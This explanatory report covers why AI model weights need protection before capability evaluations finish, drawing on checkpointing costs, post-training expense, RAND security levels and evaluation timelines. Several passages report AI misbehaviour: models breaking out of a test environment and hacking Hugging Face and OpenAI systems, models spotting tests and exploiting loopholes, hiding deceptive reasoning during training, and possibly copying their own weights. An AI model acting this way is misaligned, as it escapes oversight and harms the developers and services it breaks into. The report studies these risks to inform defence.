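# Why model weights need protection before capability evaluations can run

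## How a large model is trained, saved and tested

Large AI models, such as the ones behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The model weights are the numbers that record these strengths, one for each connection. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024, has 405 billion of them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a long process in which the network works through examples, and when the network makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance.

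Anyone who has a model's weights can run and modify the model on their own computers, where the developer can't see what they do. This makes the weights worth stealing, and theft becomes a public safety risk if the model can, for instance, help a novice build a biological weapon. Several AI companies have therefore committed to guarding a model's weights more strictly once tests show that it has such an ability. But the weights exist from the first saved copy of a training run, usually before those tests are run.

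Weights are a definite thing to guard, which is partly why *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, concentrates on them. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes of storage, and most people who work with the model never need to read them in full, whereas an engineer could memorise its architecture, meaning its basic design. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) similarly contrasts weights with the know-how behind training methods, which sits in code, documents and people's heads and can be given away in a brief conversation.

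### From raw data to release

Before training begins, a developer has data and code but no model. Staff gather text, images and other material, much of it from the internet, remove duplicates and harmful content, and put the rest into a standard format. The network's weights start out as little more than random numbers.

In the next stage, pretraining, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run the data through the network for weeks or months, and the network learns to predict it (the next word of a sentence, in the case of a language model). The developer regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the current weights, so the disks hold a series of versions of the model. Later versions are generally more capable. The version at the end of pretraining, called the base model, has broad knowledge, but the developer has not yet trained it to follow instructions or refuse dangerous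 requests.

Post-training makes the base model useful. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on chosen examples, such as radiological images for a medical model. In reinforcement learning, they reward the outputs they want and penalise the others, based on human judgements or automatic checks that code or mathematical answers are correct. Developers typically alternate between this training and testing until the model meets its specification. Each round leaves new checkpoints on disk, and developers normally keep the base model there too in case they want to start from it again. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. Testing only the base model may therefore miss much of what the finished model can do.

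Developers often use a model internally before any release. Its weights then sit on the machines that run it for the developer's staff and systems, as well as in the training cluster's storage. Engineers also build a system around the model, with additions such as web access and filters that block harmful requests. The filters are separate programs, so a copy of the weights does not include them. Bengio and colleagues single out internal systems as an area where the public and policymakers lack information. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, includes some internal models in its published assessments. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk, the company's regular risk reports cover at least any internal model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

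Release is a separate decision. Customers usually send requests over the internet, while the weights stay on servers run by the developer or its cloud provider. Some developers let another organisation run the model on its own premises. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, after which, as RAND points out, there is no value in securing particular copies. A developer can also hold a model back. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic had paused general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. Such a pause keeps the public from using a model, but any weights the company has already produced are still on its disks.

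### Why there are so many copies

Checkpoints exist chiefly because hardware breaks. Thousands of chips train a model in one joint calculation, so when one fails, the whole run has to go back to the last saved state. *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling*, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, bases its figures on Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B. That run used 16,384 GPUs (graphics processing units, the usual training chips) for 54 days and had 419 failures, about one every three hours. Each GPU would therefore fail only about once every 50,000 hours, or nearly six years. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs with the same failure rate would have a failure every 30 minutes.

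How often to save is then a balance between two costs. Saving takes time, and so does repeating the work done since the last save. Let c be the time that one save takes, t the interval between saves, g the number of GPUs and λ the failure rate of each. The share of time lost is

L(t) = c/t + gλt/2

Here c/t is the share of training time spent saving, and gλt/2 is the share spent repeating lost work, since failures arrive at the rate gλ and on average come halfway through an interval. The total is smallest when t = √(2c/gλ). For the Llama run, where a save took about 2.5 seconds, Epoch AI put the best interval at about four minutes, with a loss of 2.1 per cent of training time. By the same formula, saving only once an hour would waste about 16 per cent.

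At one save every four minutes, a 54-day run would produce more than 19,000 saves. That interval is a calculated ideal, and Meta's real schedule may have differed. Developers can also overwrite old saves instead of keeping them. Even so, a recent and complete copy exists at practically every moment after the first few minutes of the run. Each copy holds the weights and the other values the training algorithm needs in order to resume. Epoch AI allows three four-byte numbers for each weight, which comes to nearly five terabytes for Llama. The weights alone take up a third of that.

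Some saves are kept only in memory and never reach a disk. When Google DeepMind trained Gemini, chips held copies of one another's data in memory, and Epoch AI expects this method to suit very large clusters because it is several times faster. But copies in memory do not survive a power cut or a fire, so a developer still needs some on lasting storage. Routine maintenance, which happened about once a day in the Llama run, also requires these lasting copies. Even a developer that relies mainly on memory will therefore have written many full copies to disk long before the run ends.

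The number of copies of a model's weights matters for security. RAND lists 38 ways to get at model weights, including looking for additional copies on less secure systems. Securing the main store does not protect an old checkpoint on a weaker machine. RAND considers bringing all copies together on a few monitored systems a precondition for many other protections.

### What the tests measure

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, compares the safety policies of twelve AI companies and finds that the most common concerns are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The tests vary a good deal. Anthropic tested its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet by running trials of how much it helped novices, measuring how well it could automate the work of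 acquiring a pathogen, and scoring it on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology tasks.

A low score means little unless the testers have tried hard to get a high one, since a model may fail only because it lacks the right tools or prompt. Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability with fine-tuning, tools and prompting. Seven of the twelve policies include an intention to do it, and it is a large part of why a thorough evaluation takes weeks. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so even thorough elicitation could miss a dangerous ability.

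A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a policy requires stronger protection. Companies set thresholds by describing how a model could contribute to a catastrophe and working out what it would have to be able to do. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. One way to reach the "Critical" threshold is to enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold usually takes judgement as well as scores. Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds for flexibility, while xAI and the coding company Magic rely more on numerical benchmarks.

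### From a threshold to a strength of protection

Eleven of the twelve policies that METR examined include security for model weights. Most of them require the developer to be able to protect its weights from a certain kind of attacker if tests show that a model has reached a certain threshold. To write such a rule, a company needs a way to describe how strong its protection is, and RAND's scale has become a common reference. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers that a system can likely defeat. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

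| Level | Attackers that a system at this level can likely stop | A measure that RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make opportunistic attempts with moderate effort | Storage of weights on servers only, never on local devices |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees | Access only through software that makes copying harder |
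| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hacking organisations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave the weight store |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states (RAND asks only that the claim be plausible) | Storage on a completely isolated network |

RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed much more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND judged SL5 impossible in 2024 and warned that some of the work towards the higher levels may take years, so a company cannot switch to a higher level on the day a test result comes in.

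Companies attach these levels to thresholds in different ways. In February 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) recommended a minimum level for each of its thresholds, which it calls "critical capability levels". The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), has a higher standard for misuse risk. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes this standard, "Security Level 2+", as SL2 with further measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. For a model that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", but it does not promise to do so alone. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* separates its two thresholds partly by when safeguards are required. A "Critical" model needs them during development,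 regardless of release plans.

Ordinary company security covers early checkpoints from the start, and Google DeepMind (2025) stated in September that it also applies some mitigations before a model reaches a threshold. The move to a stronger level of security comes only after the test result, which can take a long time to arrive. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, allows risk assessment both during development and after deployment.

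A theft of the weights before testing is finished cannot be undone. By 2024, RAND had counted one clear leak of a leading model that nobody could reverse, and a second that was open to argument. The press reports it cites concern Meta and the French company Mistral. Bengio and colleagues note that nobody can recall weights that developers publish on purpose, either.

Companies decide how strongly to protect a model's weights by looking at test results, which often arrive weeks or months after the first full checkpoint. Nobody can undo a theft that happens during this timing gap.

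## What a thief gains from an unfinished model

A thief who copies a checkpoint gets the model as it was when the developer saved it. Some checkpoints still need weeks of pretraining, while others need only the last days of post-training. The danger of a stolen copy depends on how much training remains and whether the thief can complete it.

### What a checkpoint holds at each stage

Partway through pretraining, a model has broad but patchy knowledge. Like the finished base model, it has not been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. A thief would have to finish the pretraining, which takes suitable data, working software and a large number of chips, and then do all of the post-training. A full checkpoint makes it easier to finish the pretraining, because the thief can resume directly from it.

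The copy also has to be complete and consistent. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for many strangers to train a model together without any of them holding all of it. Each participant has a few layers, and the system regularly alters neighbouring layers in ways that cancel out, so layers saved at different times no longer fit together. Repairing such a mismatched set took at least 60 per cent of the tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) needed to train from scratch. An ordinary company checkpoint lacks this protection. All its parts were saved at the same time, so a thief can continue from all the training done up to then.

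A thief who steals the weights at the end of pretraining gets a base model with most of the knowledge that the released version will have. For misuse, the base model has an advantage over the released version because it has no refusal training to remove. Inexpensive supervised fine-tuning can teach it to answer questions helpfully.

Developers can reduce what a thief gains from a stolen base model by changing its training data. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes mixing short alignment texts into the pretraining data, where they make up about 0.55 per cent of the total. The experiments used models of 1.7 and 3 billion weights, far smaller than the leading ones. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful examples from the training data can be ten times more effective against later harmful fine-tuning than defences added after training, though it may also remove some useful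 abilities.

A model midway through reinforcement learning may be the most attractive to a thief, since it can have most of its final ability but little or no safety training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives a clear example. DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero from the base version of an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, without supervised fine-tuning. It rewarded the model only for correct answers in mathematics, coding and logic and for putting its answers in the right format. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

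The finished model, R1, went through further supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and scored 79.8 per cent. DeepSeek used rewards for general behaviour, including one for safety, only in the final 400 of the last stage's 1,700 steps. A thief with R1-Zero would therefore have had nearly all of R1's mathematical ability in a model that nobody had trained to be harmless. R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and mixed languages, but these faults would put off customers more than a determined thief. R1-Zero's score jumped at step 8,200, when the researchers doubled the maximum length of its answers, so a copy from just before that point would have been noticeably weaker.

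### How ability grows across public checkpoints

Companies with leading closed models do not publish their intermediate checkpoints, so the best measurements come from open projects. The Allen Institute for AI releases checkpoints from throughout the training of its Olmo models. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) tested these checkpoints on 7,000 everyday tasks across 14 topics, such as cooking or selling a share in a flat. The model writes out the steps, and a second model checks them for any mistake that would defeat the purpose. The score is the percentage of answers without such a mistake. The second model agreed with the majority of human raters on 80.5 per cent of a sample of 200 answers.

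The scores below come from a table in the paper that also lists formatting errors. Another table in the paper gives somewhat higher scores for the same checkpoints, but the pattern is similar.

| Point in training | Olmo 2 7B | Olmo 2 32B | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of pretraining | 0.0 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| 5% | 1.8 | 6.0 | 8.2 |
| 10% | 2.9 | 9.3 | 11.6 |
| 20% | 4.3 | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| 40% | 5.1 | 9.4 | 13.5 |
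| 60% | 6.0 | 12.5 | 17.9 |
| 80% | 6.5 | 12.6 | 17.4 |
| 100% | 6.6 | 15.0 | 17.2 |
| After midtraining | 17.9 | 32.3 | 21.5 |
| After post-training | 27.6 | 40.1 | 29.8 |

(The number before "B" is the number of weights in billions. Midtraining is a short extra stage on specially chosen data.)

Much of the gain during pretraining comes early. Olmo 3 7B reached two thirds of its final pretraining score after a tenth of the run and did not improve on this test after 60 per cent. The 32-billion-weight Olmo 2 scored almost as well after 5 per cent of its pretraining as the 7-billion-weight version did at the end. So an early checkpoint from a very large run could match the finished base model of a smaller one, though the table shows this only for two models on one test.

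The largest gains come after pretraining, in stages that use little data. Midtraining more than doubled Olmo 2 32B's score. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 7B was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining, 150 billion in midtraining and 45 billion in post-training. The two later stages used about 3 per cent as many tokens as pretraining and raised the score from 17.2 to 29.8.

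A thief who took an early checkpoint might not be able to make up the difference with good post-training. Chang and colleagues applied the same post-training recipe to Olmo 3 7B checkpoints from different points in pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning added between 3.4 and 5.4 points at every checkpoint, but reinforcement learning added 3.6 points to the checkpoint 10 per cent of the way through pretraining and 20.3 points to the final one. They explain that reinforcement learning amplifies abilities the model picked up in pretraining. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly describes it in its subtitle as "sparse policy selection, not capability learning". If they are right, an early checkpoint is worth much less than its score suggests, because post-training also improves it less.

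However, these are small models and harmless tasks. Writing reliable instructions is closer to what a would-be weapon maker needs than answering multiple-choice questions, but a good score on recipes does not establish laboratory skill. Specialised abilities may also appear at different points in training.

### What it costs to finish the job

Anthropic (2023) took theft into account when it defined dangerous models in the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with ASL-3 the first level for seriously dangerous models. A model belonged there if it could substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate on its own. It also belonged there if it met either condition after extra work, such as fine-tuning, adding tools or improving prompts, that cost less than 1 per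 cent of its total training cost.

Anthropic gave two reasons for ignoring a model's refusals when deciding its level. Fine-tuning could "almost certainly" strip out safety training within the 1 per cent budget, and the standard applied if a model was dangerous "at any stage in its training", such as after pretraining but before the company had taught it to refuse. The level therefore depended on the model's underlying knowledge and abilities, which a thief would get.

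The first reason has held up well. Bengio and colleagues also find that people who hold a model's weights can remove its safeguards, and that newer, more resistant training methods remain hard to test. But the 1 per cent budget is for changing how a finished model behaves, and completing an unfinished one can cost more, as DeepSeek's accounts show.

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining took 2,664,000 GPU hours, a further stage for handling longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. At $2 an hour, the total came to $5.576 million. Post-training was only 0.2 per cent of that, which fits easily within Anthropic's budget. The reinforcement learning that later turned the same base model into R1 was much more expensive. *DeepSeek-R1* gives 101,000 GPU hours for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating fine-tuning data and 41,000 for R1, or 147,000 hours and $294,000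 in all. The ratio to pretraining is

147,000 / 2,664,000 ≈ 5.5%

or roughly one hour of later work for every 18 hours of pretraining. Two of DeepSeek's numbers allow a rough check, since 512 GPUs running for 198 hours and then about 80 hours come to some 142,000 GPU hours, the total without the data creation.

DeepSeek-V3 and R1 came from the same base model, but V3, which had the cheaper post-training, scored 39.2 per cent on the AIME as released, about half of R1's score. An evaluation that spent only 1 per cent on elicitation could therefore have badly underestimated what a thief would get by spending 5 per cent. A thief can also apply post-training methods invented after the theft to a stolen base model.

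Other open projects report widely varying training requirements. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports using about 235,000 GPU hours for pretraining and 4,000 for post-training. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports days instead of GPU hours, because post-training involved running each stage several times to find good settings. Its 32-billion-weight model took about 47 days of pretraining and nine of post-training.

| Model | Pretraining | Post-training | Post-training relative to pretraining |
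|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,664,000 GPU hours | 5,000 GPU hours | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (from V3's base) | as above | 147,000 GPU hours | 5.5% |
| EngGPT2 | 235,000 GPU hours | 4,000 GPU hours | 1.7% |
| Olmo 3 32B | about 47 days | about 9 days | 19% (by time) |

Reinforcement learning on a smaller model can cost very little. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* lists one published run, DeepScaleR, at 3,800 GPU hours and about $4,500.

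DeepSeek's figures also allow an estimate for a model stolen partway through pretraining. Let f be the share of pretraining already done, P the cost of the whole of pretraining, E the cost of the stage for longer texts and R the cost of the reinforcement learning. The thief still has to pay

C(f) = (1 − f)P + E + R

From scratch (f = 0), this comes to 2.93 million GPU hours, or $5.9 million. A checkpoint from 10 per cent of the way through pretraining saves the thief only 9 per cent of that. The remaining cost is about $3.2 million at the halfway point, $1.1 million at 90 per cent, and $530,000 at the end of pretraining. The saving grows in proportion to the share of pretraining already done.

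These sums are a lower limit. DeepSeek left its earlier research and trial runs out of the V3 figure, and a thief without an experienced team would waste more. Leading closed models are also much bigger. If the 5.5 per cent ratio held for a model that cost $200 million to pretrain, finishing it would cost about $11 million. Hobbyists could not afford that, but a state easily could. The ratio may well be higher for new models, since developers now get more of their gains after pretraining.

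### Whether stolen weights lose their value

Thieves would probably gain less than these costs suggest. A stolen model does not improve with the developer's next release. Models with public weights are catching up, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best closed models lead by less than a year on prominent benchmarks. A thief also needs chips to run the model. *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post that Banerjee describes as hastily written, argues that a state such as Russia could not make money by selling access to a stolen model, because the original developer has more chips and lower costs. Banerjee adds that weights reveal a model's architecture but little about how the developer trained it, unless the training data included internal documents that the model can repeat.

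How fast a copy goes stale depends on when the thief took it. Let G be the number of months between the theft and the public release, L the number of months after release until an open-weight model matches it, and F the number of months the thief needs to finish the copy. The thief then has an ability that the public cannot download for

A = G + L − F

months. Suppose that someone steals a base model like DeepSeek's two months before release and finishes it on 512 GPUs, as DeepSeek did, in about 12 days. If open models need a year to catch up, the lead is more than 13 months. If they need only two months, it shrinks to about three and a half, and nearly half of it falls before the release, when no outsider can use the model at all. So the faster open models catch up, the more of a theft's value lies in the period before release. Any decision to hold a model back, as Anthropic has done, makes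 that period longer.

By the same calculation, early checkpoints are much less useful to a thief. A thief with 512 GPUs would need about 130 days to finish a half-trained copy of DeepSeek-V3 and add R1's reinforcement learning. DeepSeek could do the rest of the pretraining in under a month with its 2,048 GPUs. The objection that stolen models go stale is therefore strong for early checkpoints stolen by thieves with few chips, but weak for base models and anything later.

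Banerjee also sees the most value in models that are not yet public, especially if they speed up AI research. In Banerjee's example, a country could overtake the leaders by stealing an internal model that makes its researchers five times as productive. Banerjee thinks an unreleased model that offered no such speed-up might not be worth much more than a released one.

A model that can help build a weapon stays dangerous after better models appear. Sella Nevo, who directs the Meselson Center at RAND, made this point in an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Nevo accepted that a stolen model becoming outdated matters in competition between countries, although even there a theft might be worth years of progress. For misuse, Nevo did not care that the company would have a better model a few months later.

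The objection from open-weight models is harder to dismiss. If anyone can already download a model with the same dangerous ability, a theft adds little. But this does not apply to the first model that crosses a threshold, because nobody can download an equivalent yet. Bengio and colleagues use "marginal risk" for the risk a model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose, and they warn that many small additions can add up to a large total. In 2023, Anthropic measured danger against a baseline that included search engines and textbooks but excluded other companies' language models, in order to avoid a "race to the bottom".

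Whether chips matter depends on what the thief wants. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo put the cost of running a large language model at usually less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens, or $5 per million. A terrorist group with a few hundred questions would spend very little. A state that wants thousands of copies to work on its own AI research needs a great many chips, but it is also the thief most likely to have them. A thief with no chips could still publish the weights out of conviction, or sell them, and others could then run them. Banerjee suggests that some states might pay $100 million or more, but doubts that the weights would be worth that much when open models are close behind.

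In its 2023 policy, Anthropic expected AI to raise the risk of catastrophe first through non-state attackers. It counted hacker groups, terrorist groups and industrial spies among them, but excluded roughly ten groups with state-level resources or backing. Non-state attackers would gain most from a finished or nearly finished model, while a well-equipped state could use almost any late checkpoint.

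### The public record of weight theft

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. In the leaks at Meta and Mistral that RAND counted, the copy that spread was one the developer had shared with outsiders, and neither leak involved a break-in at the company. Bengio and colleagues also note other breaches at leading AI companies, including one in which intruders got into Microsoft's email systems. They add that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

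In July 2026, O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, reported for the Associated Press that OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, an AI company that hosts many of the open-weight models people download. By late August, International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) had reported that the models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. It also reported that they got into OpenAI's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets, a term that usually covers passwords and access keys. Reaching secrets is not the same as copying a leading model's weights, but the incident involved a class of attacker that Banerjee lists beside states and activists, the model itself. A model might copy its own weights to computers that its developer does not monitor.

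The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none have happened. Nevo pointed Rodriguez and Harris to the SolarWinds hack, which began in 2019 and which investigators attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The intruders had about 14 months of undetected access to government departments and large companies, and outsiders still do not fully know what they took. A state that had stolen model weights would have similar reasons to keep quiet, since exposure would damage its diplomatic relations and prompt the victim to tighten its security. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train a secret passphrase into its model and later use it to recognise a stolen copy offered to the public. That check would not work on a copy that a thief runs only in private.

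## Why test results arrive after the weights exist

The gap between having the weights and having the test results is hard to close because a full evaluation has several steps, some of which depend more on people's time than on computing. Testing an unfinished model also tends to give too low a score. If the results call for stronger security, building it takes longer still.

### The steps of a full evaluation

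The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* divided evaluation into steps. The first was a quick check, mainly of growth in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better methods. If a model was notably more capable than the last fully tested one, Anthropic committed to a comprehensive assessment.

Some of that work can start before the model exists. Staff can list the ways someone might misuse a model, decide which abilities each would require, and write tests for them. But tests go out of date. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's model Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra had seen the problems during training, so its staff built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the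 Chrome browser. Those flaws had become public only between June and August 2026, so nobody could have written the test much earlier.

Once a checkpoint exists, testers need a "helpful-only" version of it, which follows instructions but has had no training to refuse harmful ones. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic tested such versions because it assumed that a thief might take the weights. At a minimum, this meant basic fine-tuning to make the model follow instructions, use tools and refuse as rarely as possible. Anthropic reported in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 (its published report on the model and its tests) that the helpful-only version still sometimes considered refusing, or did worse than it could, on a small fraction of sensitive biology tasks. The company thought the effect was too small to change its conclusions.

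Testers then add tools and scaffolding, the software that lets a model work through a long task by searching the web, running code and keeping notes. They also try different prompts. This stage has no natural end, because another week of work might always bring out a little more capability. Someone who stole the weights could spend longer on it than the testers did.

Automated tests come next and are probably the quickest part, because a developer can run many copies of a model at once. For Mythos 5, these tests included long virology tasks and a challenge in designing RNA sequences, for which the company already had scores from 57 skilled people to compare with the model's.

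Trials with people are slower. Anthropic gave seven chemists with doctorates access to Mythos 5 and three others only the internet, and outside experts graded their work. In another exercise, six biologists, three generalists and three specialists in plant disease, each worked with a specialist in using language models to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the three generalist pairs outperformed every specialist pair. The work took them 16 hours, and the graders estimated that it would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Although six pairs is a very small sample, Anthropic described this as the strongest signal from any single test that the model might be nearing its threshold for help with new kinds of weapon. The exercise used the final version of Mythos 5, so it could not begin until those weights existed. Recruiting participants and grading their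 work took more time on top of the 16 hours.

Some evidence about a model's capabilities comes only from using it for real work. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could not replace its researchers partly because staff had used it extensively before release and had seen where it fell short. Collecting that evidence took time, and the weights were on the company's machines throughout.

The last step is to decide what the results mean. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic's staff also had to forecast how much better the model might do before the next round of tests. They then wrote a report for the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who together made the decision. The evidence is often inconclusive. Anthropic promised to treat a model as over the threshold unless the company could show that the model was safely below it. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added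 safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons.

In 2025, Anthropic aimed "ideally" to finish the tests and the decision within about a month of a model becoming notably more capable. Harder cases can take longer. OpenAI first judged that Astra might reach its "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, and after more tests concluded that it had. That first judgment had already led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its protections.

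### The time that outside testers get

Companies also give some models to outside testers, usually for much less than a month. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK government's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as appropriate for most evaluations.

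According to Charnock and colleagues, testers with one to three weeks can try basic prompts and run public benchmarks, which will usually find only the obvious problems. These testers rarely have time to design new tests, build scaffolding suited to the model, or repeat failed runs. So a clean result from a one-week test is weak evidence that a dangerous ability is absent.

Longer tests take more staff time and delay releases, and their results may not apply to the released model. Developers keep changing a model in the last weeks before release, so the version that testers receive at the start of a 20-day window may differ too much from the final one. Testers get more reliable results when they can fine-tune a model or read its internal signals, but this access also gives them more ways to steal secrets, in extreme cases including the weights. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping the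 weights on the developer's own servers while testers work through a restricted connection or on site.

### Why unfinished models score too low

A developer could save time by testing checkpoints during training, but those checkpoints have not yet gone through post-training. DeepSeek's R1-Zero gained most of its mathematical ability during reinforcement learning, so a test of its base model would have missed that gain.

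Testers can make up for this by giving the checkpoint some post-training, but doing it thoroughly takes a lot of compute. The 147,000 GPU hours that DeepSeek used for R1 and its preparatory models equal about three days on the 2,048 GPUs it had used for pretraining. Repeating that for ten checkpoints would take about 30 days on the same machines, compared with about 54 days for all of pretraining. Post-training also improves an early checkpoint less, as Chang and colleagues found with Olmo 3 7B. A careful test on an early checkpoint can therefore correctly measure what a thief would get from that copy and still badly underestimate the finished model.

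Ability also doesn't have to rise in step with computation, as the plateau in Olmo 3 7B's scores and the sudden jump in R1-Zero's showed. Developers usually reduce the learning rate, which is the size of each adjustment to the weights, near the end of pretraining. Before that, large adjustments keep moving the weights away from their best values, so a checkpoint scores lower than a model whose run ended with that reduction after the same amount of computation. A thief could recover some of the difference by continuing training briefly with a lower learning rate. Testers could do the same before they start, but this would take more time.

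In recent system cards, companies have dealt with these problems by testing several versions of a model. Anthropic generally evaluates multiple snapshots and bases its decision on both the release candidates and the trend during training. For Mythos 5, it used an earlier helpful-only snapshot for the expert attempts to misuse the model, the trials measuring how much it helped people, and the automated tests on known biological weapons. It used the final version for the tests on designing new biological agents and the crop disease exercise. Using the earlier snapshot let the slower human trials begin sooner, but Anthropic did not directly compare the two versions. The company expected their dangerous abilities to be broadly similar, which is plausible for two late snapshots of one model, but nobody outside the company could check this.

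In July 2026, Anthropic reported that the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 still fell well short of the ability to run an influence campaign by itself, and that the fully trained version continued to refuse such requests. Only the finding about ability helps estimate the danger of a theft, since a thief can remove the refusals.

Testing during training may reveal deception that testing at the end would miss. In a 2026 post, a researcher at Apollo Research argues that a model might openly reason about deceiving its developer at some point during post-training and later learn to hide it, so that only an intermediate checkpoint would reveal the deception. The researcher is uncertain about this but thinks it more likely than not. Tests on intermediate checkpoints can also run alongside training, whereas tests on the final model delay its release. But this case for early testing concerns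 a model's intentions, and the finished model remains the best guide to its abilities.

### Why stopping does not remove the risk

The evaluation group METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that a safety system built on pre-release tests leaves out earlier risks, such as theft of the model, misuse by the developer's own staff, and a model pursuing goals nobody intended.

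A developer can undo the risks of customer misuse and internal use more easily than the risk of theft. If a company takes a model off its public service, customers can no longer misuse it. If staff stop using it, the risks of internal use end too. If the company stops training, however, the weights remain on its disks, and someone can still steal them. METR therefore considers training much less reversible than release or internal use. A bad test result can reliably stop a release, but it can't undo the creation of the weights.

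One possible reply is that a developer can delete the weights. In the 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic promised to do so if it could not protect a model well enough by any other means, though it expected this to be rarely necessary. Deletion prevents later theft if the company finds every copy, but it does nothing about a copy stolen during the weeks of testing. The company would also have to throw away a model that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars. METR's argument also treats possessing weights as dangerous only without strong security, so a developer that already protects the model well enough can take its time testing it.

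METR still calls testing before release likely necessary, because it can prevent outsiders from using a company's service for cybercrime or to learn how to make weapons of mass destruction. Testing also helps protect against theft, though less directly. A company keeps a successful model for months or years after testing it, often on many more machines than before, and a late result can still lead to better protection during that time. But METR wants more attention to earlier work. It asks developers to forecast what their next models will be able to do, to test at the latest before widespread internal use, and to secure the weights they have before they build anything more powerful.

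### How long better security takes to build

Getting a test result quickly does little to prevent theft if the developer needs another year to act on it. RAND's 2024 report warned that some of the work of securing weights may take years, and the measures it lists show why.

SL3, the level meant to stop criminal groups and insiders, depends largely on organisation and software. A company has to reduce the number of people who can reach the weights, build interfaces that make copying hard, watch for threats from its own staff and pay skilled outsiders to attack its systems. Anthropic expected to need between 5 and 10 per cent of its employees in security or related work to meet its own similar standard, ASL-3, and a company that starts with fewer has to hire more.

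SL4, which is meant to defend against most operations by leading state hackers, moves the essential protections from software into hardware and may require changes to how data centres work. It also relies on confidential computing, in which chips keep data protected even while they process it. The experts RAND interviewed agreed that this was an important next step, but in mid-2024 the technology was not ready for production. SL5 was out of reach at the time, and RAND thought that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to achieve it. RAND advised any organisation that has to move up several levels within a few years to identify the slowest measures at the higher levels and start them immediately, alongside the easier work at the lower levels.

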